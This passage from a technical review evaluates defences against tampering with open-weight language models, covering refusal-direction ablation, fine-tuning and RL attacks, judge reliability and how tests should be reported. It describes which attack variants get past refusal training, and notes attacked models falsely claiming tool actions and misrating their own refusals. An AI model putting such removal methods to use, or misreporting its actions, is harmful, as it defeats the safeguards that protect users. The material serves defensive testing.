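Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Let $p$ be how far a prompt's activation extends along the estimated refusal direction. INSEP trains the model to reduce

$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmful}}(p) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{harmless}}(p)}.$$

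If harmful prompts average 4 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and both groups have a variance of 1, then $d$ is 8. If the averages are equal, $d$ is 0 and the attacker learns nothing about refusal by subtracting them.

In each training step, INSEP selects the prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart and recomputes the direction. Other terms train the model to keep refusing harmful requests, including after a prefilled opening, and to keep answering harmless ones. Without these terms, the model could make the two groups overlap by losing its refusals.

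On Llama-3.2-1B, the direction separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly before training and no better than chance afterwards. The model still distinguished them internally, since another direction separated them 99.9% of the time. But removing that second direction raised the harm score only to 0.036 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale, compared with 0.395 on the undefended model. Evidently, a direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without controlling refusal.

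### Seven defences under five attacks

Brugere and colleagues then compared seven defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters: INSEP, ART, AMRA, Booster, Circuit Breakers, LAT and ReFAT. LAT trains a model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and ReFAT trains it to refuse while its refusal direction is ablated. The team trained each defence three times per model, with its published default settings.

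Four of the five attacks, including standard ablation and Heretic, edit the weights to remove refusal. One of these, called SOM, removes several directions instead of one. The fifth attack is prefilling. For each defended model, the team combined harm $H$ with measures of usefulness:

$$\text{score} = (1 - H) \times \min(\text{coherence}, \text{directness}, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{undefended}}}\right).$$

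Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. The table gives averages across eight models, except for AMRA, where the average covers seven.

| Defence | Average harm | Score with average harm | Score with harm from the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
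| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |

INSEP had the lowest average harm on all eight models and the lowest harm under the strongest attack on seven. On Mistral-7B, Circuit Breakers did slightly better against the strongest attack, but only 62% of the model's answers were coherent. AMRA had the second-lowest harm, largely because it had broken some of the models. On Gemma-2-2B, only 17% of answers addressed the question.

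Measured harm depended heavily on the choice of attack. With LAT, average harm was 0.003 under prefilling but 0.506 under Heretic. Heretic was the strongest attack on every undefended model but among the weakest against INSEP, where SOM was strongest on four of the eight models. A tester who used only the attack that worked best on the undefended model would therefore overrate INSEP.

The grid probably exaggerates INSEP's lead over some rivals, because the default settings may not suit those rivals. When the team tried 100 versions of each of five defences on Qwen2.5-7B, AMRA's score rose from 0.416 to 0.743 at best, and Circuit Breakers' from 0.459 to 0.763. INSEP had scored 0.864 with its defaults. But the best version of Circuit Breakers still had a harm score of 0.824 under standard ablation. Its average was high only because the other four attacks had almost no effect.

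ReFAT's poor result also conflicts with tests by Muhamed and colleagues, where a published ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B held standard ablation to 4.4%. Those tests used a different base model and a different trained copy of the defence, and either difference could explain the gap.

### Letting the attacker estimate again

A defence can spoil one estimate of the refusal direction while leaving refusal just as easy to remove. The simplest example is a defence that rotates the direction. An attacker who reuses the original model's direction would ablate the wrong one, but could find the new one by repeating the calculation on the defended model. When Muhamed and colleagues tested such a rotation, ablation succeeded 68% of the time after they re-estimated the direction. Against a simpler decoy, whose strength grew in proportion to the refusal signal, it succeeded 92% of the time.

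Most of the tests above let the attacker estimate a new direction on the defended model. This is the minimum for a fair test, but a capable attacker can also adapt after the first attempt. Muhamed and colleagues tested this by estimating a direction, removing it, and estimating again with the removal in place, up to eight times. The highest attack success rate at any stage was 65% for DDO, 60% for ReFAT, 58% for RepBend (which reshapes the model's activations during training) and 75% for Circuit Breakers.

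They acknowledge that repeated estimation remains a problem for every defence they tested. DDO's conversation score was still 5.82 out of 10 after eight rounds, compared with 7.89 for the undefended model before any attack, so the attack had not reduced the model's output to gibberish. They also recommend tests that use more rounds, remove several directions together, and estimate the directions in other ways.

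The difference between 1.8% and 65% doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The lower figure averages three judges and comes from a version of DDO with one decoy neuron per layer, while the higher one uses a single judge and comes from a version with more varied decoys. Varying the decoys helps against the removal of many directions but weakens protection against the removal of one. In a separate experiment, the success rate of one-direction ablation rose from 10% to 27% as the number of decoys per layer increased from one to four. A developer should therefore choose one version for release and run every attack on it.

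Another adjustment is to measure activations at a different place in the prompt. Attackers usually use the last token, and INSEP reduces the difference between harmful and harmless prompts only there. When Brugere and colleagues let three weight-editing attacks search the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B, the strongest attack did much more harm to the defended models:

| Defence | Last position only | Last five positions |
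|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.328 |
| ART | 0.049 | 0.538 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.135 | 0.776 |
| None | 0.793 | 0.795 |

ART looked better than INSEP before the search but much worse after it. The search barely changed the result on the undefended model, so its effect on the defended models shows how much their protection had depended on which positions the attacker used. Brugere and colleagues then trained a version of INSEP on all five positions, which lowered the harm score to 0.133. Like the patches for TAR and TokenBuncher, this version covers only a known attack.

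The attacker's choice of prompts for estimating the direction seems to matter less for INSEP. Most of the attacks used roughly the same public datasets as INSEP's training, which could have favoured the defence. But on Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who used unrelated prompts still reached a harm score of only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who uses gradients to search the defended model for new refusal directions, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on ordinary models. Brugere and colleagues also didn't test the repeated estimation that weakened DDO. DDO isn't in the grid because Muhamed and colleagues released it after the INSEP experiments had finished. Nobody has yet shown how INSEP and DDO compare under the same adaptive attacks.

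### Resistance to ablation doesn't carry over to fine-tuning

SEAM, which was built against SFT, gave little protection from ablation, and defences built against ablation are similarly weak against SFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, ART cut ablation success from 99% to 65% but did not reduce SFT success, which was 76.8% with ART and 76.6% without it. Combining ART with TAR reduced success to 67% for ablation and 43% for SFT, so each method helped, but both attacks still worked on many prompts.

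INSEP gave no meaningful protection from SFT either. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. All seven defences in the grid finished within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four had higher harm scores than it, including Booster, which was designed to resist fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues left SFT out of their main evaluation, partly because it didn't distinguish between the defences. That is sensible for comparing ablation defences, but an attacker with the weights can choose SFT, and all seven were about equally ineffective against it.

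HARC is another example, although Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) designed it to resist jailbreak prompts, not attackers with access to the weights. It starts from the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal that Zhao and colleagues found. HARC trains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions together, while it reads the prompt and while it writes the answer. This makes it harder for a jailbreak to suppress refusal alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak from 43% to 9%.

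Chua and colleagues found that about 160 harmful fine-tuning examples were enough to break HARC. They suggest that HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's activations, which is also why it does little damage to general ability. They don't report testing it against refusal ablation or attacks designed specifically for it. HARC's training brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together, so removing one might also remove much of the other. A tester therefore can't assume that a defence based on internal directions will survive an attack on those directions.

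## Measuring what an attack achieved

A model that answers every harmful request may still be useless to an attacker, so two models that comply equally often may not be equally dangerous. Feng and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) at different learning rates. Their judge marked 65.5% of the model's answers to StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe at the middle rate and 68.1% at the highest. The attack at the highest rate would look slightly better by compliance alone, but on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, the resulting model got only 11.8% right, compared with 52.1% for the model trained at the middle rate.

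Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this kind of loss on harmless subjects such as maths and biology, where answers are easy to check. They trained models to refuse questions on these subjects, then tried eight jailbreaks, one using fine-tuning and seven using prompts. All eight got past the refusals in the models that refused maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The design suits tampering tests well because it measures the quality of forbidden answers without producing dangerous text.

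A test therefore needs several measures:

| What the tester wants to know | What to measure | Mistake this helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still refuse? | Refusals, separately from answer quality | Treating bad answers as refusals |
| Would its answers help an attacker? | Correctness on hard harmful tasks | Treating fluent nonsense as success |
| Is it still capable? | Several tests of general ability | Counting a broken model as a successful attack |
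| Was the defended model useful to begin with? | Ability and refusals of harmless prompts before the attack | Crediting a defence that ruined the model |
| How long did the defence last? | All of these at intervals during the attack | Missing a temporary peak in harmfulness |

### Choosing and checking the judge

Judges differ in what they count as harmful. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for compliance, so they counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Feng and colleagues told their second judge to give zero to incoherent, evasive or unrealistic answers and to rate the rest for usefulness. The StrongREJECT rubric, which Hossain and colleagues used, scores refusal, specificity and convincingness separately. These separate scores help distinguish a model that refuses from one that answers badly, but a convincing answer can still be wrong.

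Judges also make mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected attack success rate (ASR) is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

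*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, compared a judge with human raters on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, or 13.7%. Such false positives distort the results most when a defence works. With these error rates, a model that gave harmful answers to 5% of prompts would appear to do so for about 18%, while a true rate of 60% would be measured as about 65%.

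In all 43 cases, the model refused and then added harmless text on the same subject, such as an explanation of the danger. A judge with this bias could misjudge the extended refusals that Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to give, which discuss the topic before declining.

Published error rates are easy to misread. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked a judge on 270 answers and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. Both figures are shares of all 270 answers, not of the safe or harmful answers alone. The paper's other figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe answers and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. Because most of the answers were harmful, the judge missed more harmful answers than it wrongly flagged safe ones, which lowered the measured success rate.

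The judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false positives on the first model and misses more harmful answers from the second. A defence can change how a model writes, so the tester should check the judge separately on each defended and each attacked model.

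*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the most worrying evidence about judges. Its human raters labelled 6,642 answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had flagged as harmful, taken from four models under five prompting attacks. The raters agreed with the classifier on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear.) Four other judges, tested on a balanced subset, did little better than chance on average.

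The raters saw only answers that one classifier had already flagged, so these figures don't show that judges are close to random in every test. The selection left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. One of the attacks also made as many as 10,000 attempts per prompt, which gave the classifier many chances to make a mistake. The study shows that a judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still judge the answers an attack search selects poorly.

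Adding more judges may not help, since for some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Showing the judge less text sometimes helps. Feng and colleagues compared judges with human labels on 480 answers, and their main judge matched the human labels best when given only the answer, without the harmful question.

Harmfulness scores also depend on the choice of judge. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacked models with GPT-4o-mini and with a smaller classifier. After malicious attacks, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.85 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.76 with the classifier. A threshold for passing the test therefore means little unless the tester names the judge.

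### Choosing the test prompts

If the test prompts resemble the attack's training data, a high score may partly reflect what the model memorised. Feng and colleagues therefore attacked with BeaverTails prompts but tested on HarmBench (400 prompts) and StrongREJECT (313 prompts). A stricter design also keeps the final test prompts separate from those used to build the defence or choose attack settings.

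The prompts also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large jailbreak study, in which unattacked models were counted as failing on 31% to 52% of them. One of the prompts asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. A model that answers the other nine hasn't necessarily lost any safety training.

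### Setting a utility constraint

Hossain and colleagues based their 10% limit on MMLU-Pro alone, partly because other abilities usually fell too. When an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, scores for instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. But a utility constraint also has to catch attacks that destroy another ability without lowering the score on the main test.

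Kabir and Tiganj report such a case. Their SFT attack lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average on five multiple-choice benchmarks only from 59.9 to 56.5, which a 10% limit would allow, but the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 68.9 to 24.9. At least one ability test should therefore require the model to write its own answers, and the attack should have to stay within the limit on each test separately.

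Lucky guesses complicate the limit. Suppose a model scores 30% on a test with four options, where guessing gives 25%. A 10% limit lets the score fall to 27%, by which point the model has lost three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. If $g$ is the score from guessing, the tester can instead require

$$\frac{U(a(M)) - g}{U(M) - g} \ge \tau,$$

where $U(M)$ is the defended model's score, $U(a(M))$ is its score after the attack, and $\tau$ is the share of ability that it must keep. The problem is smaller on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

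The TAR results showed that the tester also needs a separate limit on the damage the defence itself does. That limit should cover refusals of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as those in XSTest, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would seem very secure.

The right limit depends on the attacker's goal, so the tester should report results at several limits. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed their limit from 10% to 20%, the harmfulness scores rose further, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

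Measurement error also affects which models pass. Hossain and colleagues measured MMLU-Pro accuracy on 560 questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error is about 2.1 points, and a 10% limit on the relative loss allows a fall of only 4.5 points. In a search over many settings, some models will therefore pass by luck. Retesting each chosen model on new questions would catch many of them.

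### WMDP-evil and its limits

General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model can help with dangerous work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a more direct measure, a set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, written by specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. At least two experts checked each question. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the most hazardous information or leads up to it, so a high score suggests relevant expertise but doesn't prove that a model could guide an attack.

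Many of the questions look harmless, so a well-aligned model will answer them. Feng and colleagues wanted questions that such a model would refuse, so they built WMDP-evil. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each question with a malicious purpose and then make the wording more openly harmful. They kept only the versions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. In one example, a question about encryption for an office wireless network became one from someone breaking into an embassy's network. The correct answer was supposed to stay the same.

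A low score on WMDP-evil is hard to interpret because it mixes refusal with ignorance. Let $r$ be the share of questions the model refuses and $k$ the share to which it knows the answer. If it guesses on the rest, and refuses known and unknown questions equally often, its expected accuracy is

$$(1-r)\left(k + \frac{1-k}{4}\right).$$

The unattacked Qwen2.5-7B scored 15%. A model that knew none of the answers and refused 40% of the questions would get the same score, as would one that knew two-thirds of the answers and refused 80%. The tester should therefore report the refusal rate separately, along with accuracy on the questions the model answered.

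A high score can also overstate what an attack achieved, because an attacker could often get the answer from an untampered model by asking the original, polite version of the question. The reinforcement-learning (RL) attack raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 65%, but much of the gain probably came from the model no longer refusing openly malicious questions. Testing the same models on the original questions would show how many they could already answer.

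The rewriting may also have introduced errors, since a new purpose can change which option is best, and Feng and colleagues describe no expert check of the rewritten questions. Choosing one of four options is also much easier than planning or carrying out a task. Feng and colleagues say that few benchmarks measure the ability to do complex, dangerous work. Some of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, come closer to measuring it. WMDP-evil is still useful for comparing attacks on the same model, as the two SFT results for Qwen2.5-7B show.

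### Three attacks with similar harm scores

Kabir and Tiganj studied how attacked models with similar harm scores can differ. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with SFT, RL and refusal ablation, using 64 harmful prompts for SFT and RL. GPT-4o-mini then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to AdvBench and HEx-PHI from 1 to 5, and all six attacked models scored close to 5.

Their other measures differed widely. All figures in the table are percentages. "Complied" is the share of harmful prompts that a model answered in a test combining HarmBench with part of BabyBLUE, a benchmark that checks whether harmful answers are valid. "Complied with a valid answer" leaves out answers that failed the check.

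| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | RL | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Following instructions | 68.9 | 24.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen | Writing code | 85.4 | 71.3 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Qwen | Grade-school maths | 83.8 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | Complied | 23.6 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 68.7 |
| Qwen | Complied with a valid answer | 19.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Llama | Following instructions | 60.3 | 23.6 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
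| Llama | Writing code | 68.3 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama | Grade-school maths | 76.9 | 2.4 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Llama | Complied | 23.3 | 46.0 | 80.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama | Complied with a valid answer | 21.8 | 30.9 | 66.4 | 60.0 |

SFT did the most damage, particularly to Llama, which could no longer write working code. The SFT version of Llama scored about 4.9 out of 5 on AdvBench but complied with only 46% of the prompts in the combined test. A tester who used AdvBench alone would have rated it almost as dangerous as the RL version, which gave valid harmful answers more than twice as often.

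RL left most of Llama's abilities intact but worsened some of its other behaviour. Its accuracy fell from 55.0 to 45.0 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 64.1 to 49.1 on a test of social bias.

Kabir and Tiganj also asked the models to assess the harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated whether each request broke safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much practical help with harm it sought. The RL models gave much the same ratings as the original models, while the SFT models' ratings collapsed. RL had evidently taught the models to comply with requests they could still identify as harmful.

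These judgements could still affect behaviour. When a prompt told the models to first consider whether answering would be unsafe, the RL models' harm scores fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and to 2.7 for Llama. The SFT version of Qwen fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj describe SFT models in general as unresponsive to this prompt, but the contrast with RL holds only for Qwen. The SFT version of Llama fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly lower than the RL version.

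An attacker can leave out the reminder, so the result offers little protection for open-weight models. It matters more for testing, because a system prompt that mentions safety could make a successful RL attack look like a failure, much as Meta's default prompt hid the effect of ablation on Llama-2. Asking a model about its own safety is even less reliable, since most of the attacked Qwen models rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests.

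Another experiment trained each RL model on only eight prompts from a single category of harm. The models averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories. The main exception was the model trained on privacy prompts. A test limited to the attacker's training category would therefore miss most of the harm.

The RL models also tended to accept impossible requests, for example by claiming to have taken actions that needed tools they didn't have. On questions about things that don't exist, the RL versions of Qwen and Llama accepted the false premise 99% and 97% of the time, up from 61% and 16% before the attack. A model that invents answers this readily can look more helpful to a criminal than it is. An attacker can partly fix this with another 50 steps of RL that reward the model for admitting what it can't do. This reduced the false-premise rates to 79% and 2%, while the rate of valid harmful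 answers fell only slightly, from 56.2% to 54.4% for Qwen and from 66.4% to 60.9% for Llama.

RL changed the models' activations the least and SFT the most. Restoring the original refusal direction brought back much of the refusal behaviour after ablation, some after RL and none after SFT. This is consistent with ablation suppressing a fairly specific signal and SFT making broader changes. Kabir and Tiganj caution that these comparisons don't prove that the models' safety mechanisms survived or could be repaired in practice.

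The researchers also acknowledge limits to the main comparison. They trained each version only once, so another random seed might give different results. SFT and RL also differed in the number of updates, and the learning rate for SFT was 100 times higher. Stopping SFT early left the model noticeably less compliant than the RL version, while training it for longer did more damage to its abilities. Some of that damage may therefore come from these settings rather than SFT itself. The study supports the claim that similar harm scores can conceal different outcomes much more strongly than the claim that SFT always does the most harm to ability.

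### Measuring throughout the attack

Scores at the end of an attack don't show how long a defence held or whether the model was more dangerous along the way. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure safety and capability at intervals and combine them into the tamper resistance integral. If $S(t)$ is safety at training step $t$, $C(t)$ is capability and the attack lasts $T$ steps, then

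$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

Because the formula multiplies the two scores at each step, a model has to be safe and capable at the same time to do well. Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step attack, but safety drops from 1 to 0.2 after 400 steps in the first and after 50 in the second. Their final scores are identical, but the average of $S(t)\,C(t)$ is about 0.50 for the first model and 0.17 for the second. Dahlgren and Muhamed's published values are evidently averages like these, since the integral would be 500 times larger.

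Researchers ran four SFT attacks on eleven models. Every 100 steps, they measured safety as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model got wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The results therefore concern hazardous knowledge. A test of refusals could instead use one minus the attack success rate as the safety score.

Phi-3-mini, a small model without a special defence, had the best score, 0.358. Latent adversarial training (LAT) scored 0.321 on Llama 3, and the undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316. Dahlgren and Muhamed say LAT did better than this baseline, but the gap is only 0.005, and changing the attack's batch size moved Llama 3.1's score by 0.022. The two models also have different base models.

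TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but this means it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The model must often have failed to give a valid answer, so some of its apparent safety was probably a formatting failure. This fits Hossain and colleagues' finding that TAR frequently left out the answer letter.

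The integral is a useful summary of how quickly a defence fades, but testers shouldn't use it to decide whether the defence passes. An attacker will stop training at the most useful checkpoint, which a good average can hide. The integral also treats every loss of capability as a failure, although self-destruction defences such as SEAM are meant to ruin the model during an attack. Testers should publish separate curves for safety and capability, and use the most harmful checkpoint that meets the utility constraint as the worst case.

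### Correcting for repeated attempts

A search that tries many attacked models also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. Kuo and colleagues, for example, counted a prompt as a success if any of 96 edited models gave an answer that the judge marked as harmful. Suppose that none of the answers is harmful, that the judge wrongly flags each one with probability $f$, and that its errors are independent. As with repeated training runs, the chance of at least one false positive in $n$ attempts is

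$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

The table gives this chance in per cent.

| Judge's false positive rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | 5 | 18 | 62 |
| 5% | 5 | 23 | 64 | 99 |

If an attack gets 96 attempts at each prompt and needs only one to be judged harmful, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would report a 62% success rate for an attack that achieved nothing, assuming its errors are independent. Real errors aren't fully independent, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other and may mislead the judge in the same way. If the judge always made the same decision about a given prompt, 96 attempts would produce no more false positives than a single attempt. The reported success rate for such an attack will therefore usually lie between 1% and 62%, and finding it requires checking the judge's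 decisions.

Real successes also accumulate when a prompt is sampled repeatedly. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers per prompt from an unattacked Llama 2 model, using very random sampling, and got at least one answer judged successful for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% with one answer per prompt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks. The two studies used different judges, but repeated sampling may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

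The untampered model should therefore get as many attempts as the attacked one, with the same sampling settings and judge. If the judge records success on 73% of prompts for the attacked model and 40% for the untampered one, the attack has added 33 percentage points, whatever the mix of real successes and judge errors in the 40%. For ablation, a further control is to make the same number of edits along random directions. These edits can garble the text much as a real attack might, so they also show whether the judge misclassifies damaged answers as harmful.

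The tester can remove most of the remaining problem by trying all 96 edits on a development set, picking the best one and running it once on new prompts. The resulting rate describes a single model that someone could use. The best-of-96 rate is still relevant if an attacker can recognise a good answer among 96, but the tester should report it separately, with the number of attempts.

Finally, people need to read some of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. If a judge classifies the attack as successful on 70% of prompts and human raters confirm 60 of 100 randomly chosen successes, the corrected rate is 42%. In one of the paper's comparisons, this correction moved the attack with the most attempts from first place to last.

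Stopping at the first flagged answer makes the correction too harsh, since a later answer to the same prompt might have been harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt. At the 22% precision in its data, one flagged answer is weak evidence of harm, but ten would include at least one harmful answer over 90% of the time if the errors were independent. The raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, and they should read some answers that the judge passed as safe, because precision doesn't measure the harm the judge missed.

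## Assembling the test suite and reporting the result

A full test runs several kinds of attack on the same defended model and reports the most harmful result among the attacks that leave the model capable. The tester has to make most of the decisions in advance, because someone who chooses the threshold, judge or budget after seeing the results can make almost any defence pass.

### The procedure in order

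1. Write down the claim, including the harm threshold, the utility limit, the judge and the test prompts. As Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a claim of resistance makes sense only for a stated budget.
2. Fix the attacker's access and budget.
3. Choose one defended checkpoint and use it for every attack. Prepare an undefended control from the same base model, with ordinary refusal training and, if possible, the same extra data. Measure harm, utility and refusals of harmless prompts on both.
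4. Attack both models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL) and refusal ablation. Search for good settings separately for each model, and give each kind of attack a similar amount of computing time.
5. Run at least one combination of these attacks.
6. Design an adaptive attack against this particular defence.
7. Repeat the strongest attacks with new random seeds, then test the chosen versions on prompts that played no part in the search.
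8. Report the worst result within the utility limit and the cost of reaching it, along with all the other results.

For the second step, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of attacker. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine, and professional teams can fully fine-tune it. The best-resourced attackers have expertise, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer.

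The budget for testing an open-weight model should match the most capable group likely to share its work, even though most users belong to the first group. A professional team can remove the refusals once and publish the result for everyone else to download. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the hosting site Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024.

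Combinations of attacks matter because one attack can make another possible. For example, RL needs some compliant answers to reinforce, and ablation or a little SFT can produce them. Three kinds of attack already give six ordered pairs, so the tester has to choose the pairs that look most dangerous for the defence.

In an adaptive attack, the tester first describes what the defence relies on, then looks for a way to remove or avoid it. For example, TokenBuncher relies on refusals that barely vary, and INSEP relies on hiding the refusal signal at one position in the prompt. The report should state how many hours the tester spent, since an adaptive attack that fails after an afternoon's work is weak evidence for the defence.

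The tester should report the cost of searching for the best attack settings separately from the cost of running the attack with them, because an attacker who learns those settings pays only for the run. The report should also include the cheapest attack that crosses the threshold, even if a more expensive one did more harm. Heretic, the automatic ablation tool, can finish in a few minutes, and the head of one AI security company told WXXI News that a laptop costing about $400 can run it.

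### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer claims that someone with the full weights and a certain computing budget cannot get harmful answers to more than 10% of test prompts without lowering the model's utility score by more than 10%. Before any attack, the defended model gives harmful answers to 3% of the prompts and has a utility score of 50, so an attack disproves the claim only if the model still scores at least 45. The tester uses 313 harmful prompts, the number in StrongREJECT.

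| Attack | Harmful answers | Utility | Utility lost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 50 | 0% | Yes |
| SFT, default settings | 6% | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| SFT, searched settings | 31% | 46 | 8% | Yes |
| SFT, aggressive settings | 78% | 29 | 42% | No |
| RL | 64% | 49.5 | 1% | Yes |
| Ablation | 57% | 48 | 4% | Yes |
| SFT with ablation | 71% | 45.5 | 9% | Yes |

The utility limit excludes aggressive SFT, which did the most harm but left the model unusable. The worst remaining result is 71%, from SFT with ablation. A tester who ran only the default SFT attack would have reported 6% and judged the defence successful.

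These percentages have a sampling error because the prompts are only a sample of what an attacker might ask. For a harm rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For RL, with $p = 0.64$ and $n = 313$, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends roughly twice that far on each side, so the true rate probably lies between 59% and 69%. The interval for SFT with ablation runs from about 66% to 76%. The intervals overlap, and if the errors were independent, chance could just account for a 7-point gap. Both attacks used the same prompts, so comparing the results prompt by prompt might settle which is stronger.

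The utility score of 45.5 is also uncertain, by about 2 points if it came from a 560-question test, so a second test could easily put the model below 45. The worst case would then be RL's 64%. The defence fails either way, and a good report would say so to show that the verdict doesn't depend on half a point of utility.

### What the results allow the tester to say

| Sentence | Do the results support it? |
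|---|---|
| "After an SFT attack with default settings, the model gave harmful answers to 6% of prompts." | Yes, but it is misleading without the other results |
| "The model resists fine-tuning." | No, because searched SFT reached 31% |
| "An attacker with this access and budget can get harmful answers to about 71% of prompts while keeping 91% of the utility score." | Yes, with the sampling error and the doubt about utility |
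| "An attacker can get harmful answers to at most 71% of prompts." | No, because an untested attack might do better |
| "RL did more harm than searched SFT." | Yes, for these two searches |
| "RL breaks the defence but SFT doesn't." | No, because both exceed the 10% threshold |
| "SFT with ablation is stronger than RL." | Not yet, because the gap could be chance |
| "The defence makes no difference." | No, because this needs the results for the undefended control |

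The mistake in the fourth sentence is easy to make, because Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour. A tampering attack may well do more harm than any jailbreak prompt, so it can serve as a cautious estimate for an attacker who can only type prompts. But for an attacker who can tamper, each successful attack gives only a minimum for the harm they could do. The 5-point sampling error doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. Tse and colleagues recommend reporting wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, because safeguards may not last after release.

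Readers need the control to interpret the last sentence. If the undefended model's worst case were 73%, the defence would have achieved almost nothing against this attacker. If it were 95%, the defence would have noticeably reduced harm but still not met the claim made for it.

Sometimes the results for a defence support a narrow claim but not a broad one. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with CRL, which extends Circuit Breakers. After fine-tuning on harmless data, its average harmfulness was 0.26 on the StrongREJECT scale, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. These results support the claim that CRL helped this model keep its refusals when users fine-tuned it on harmless data, but not the claim that CRL made it tamper-resistant.

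A claim should also specify the exact model version. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, available tools or release method. Even a small round of extra safety training could affect a tamper-resistance claim, since it changes the weights that the attacks start from.

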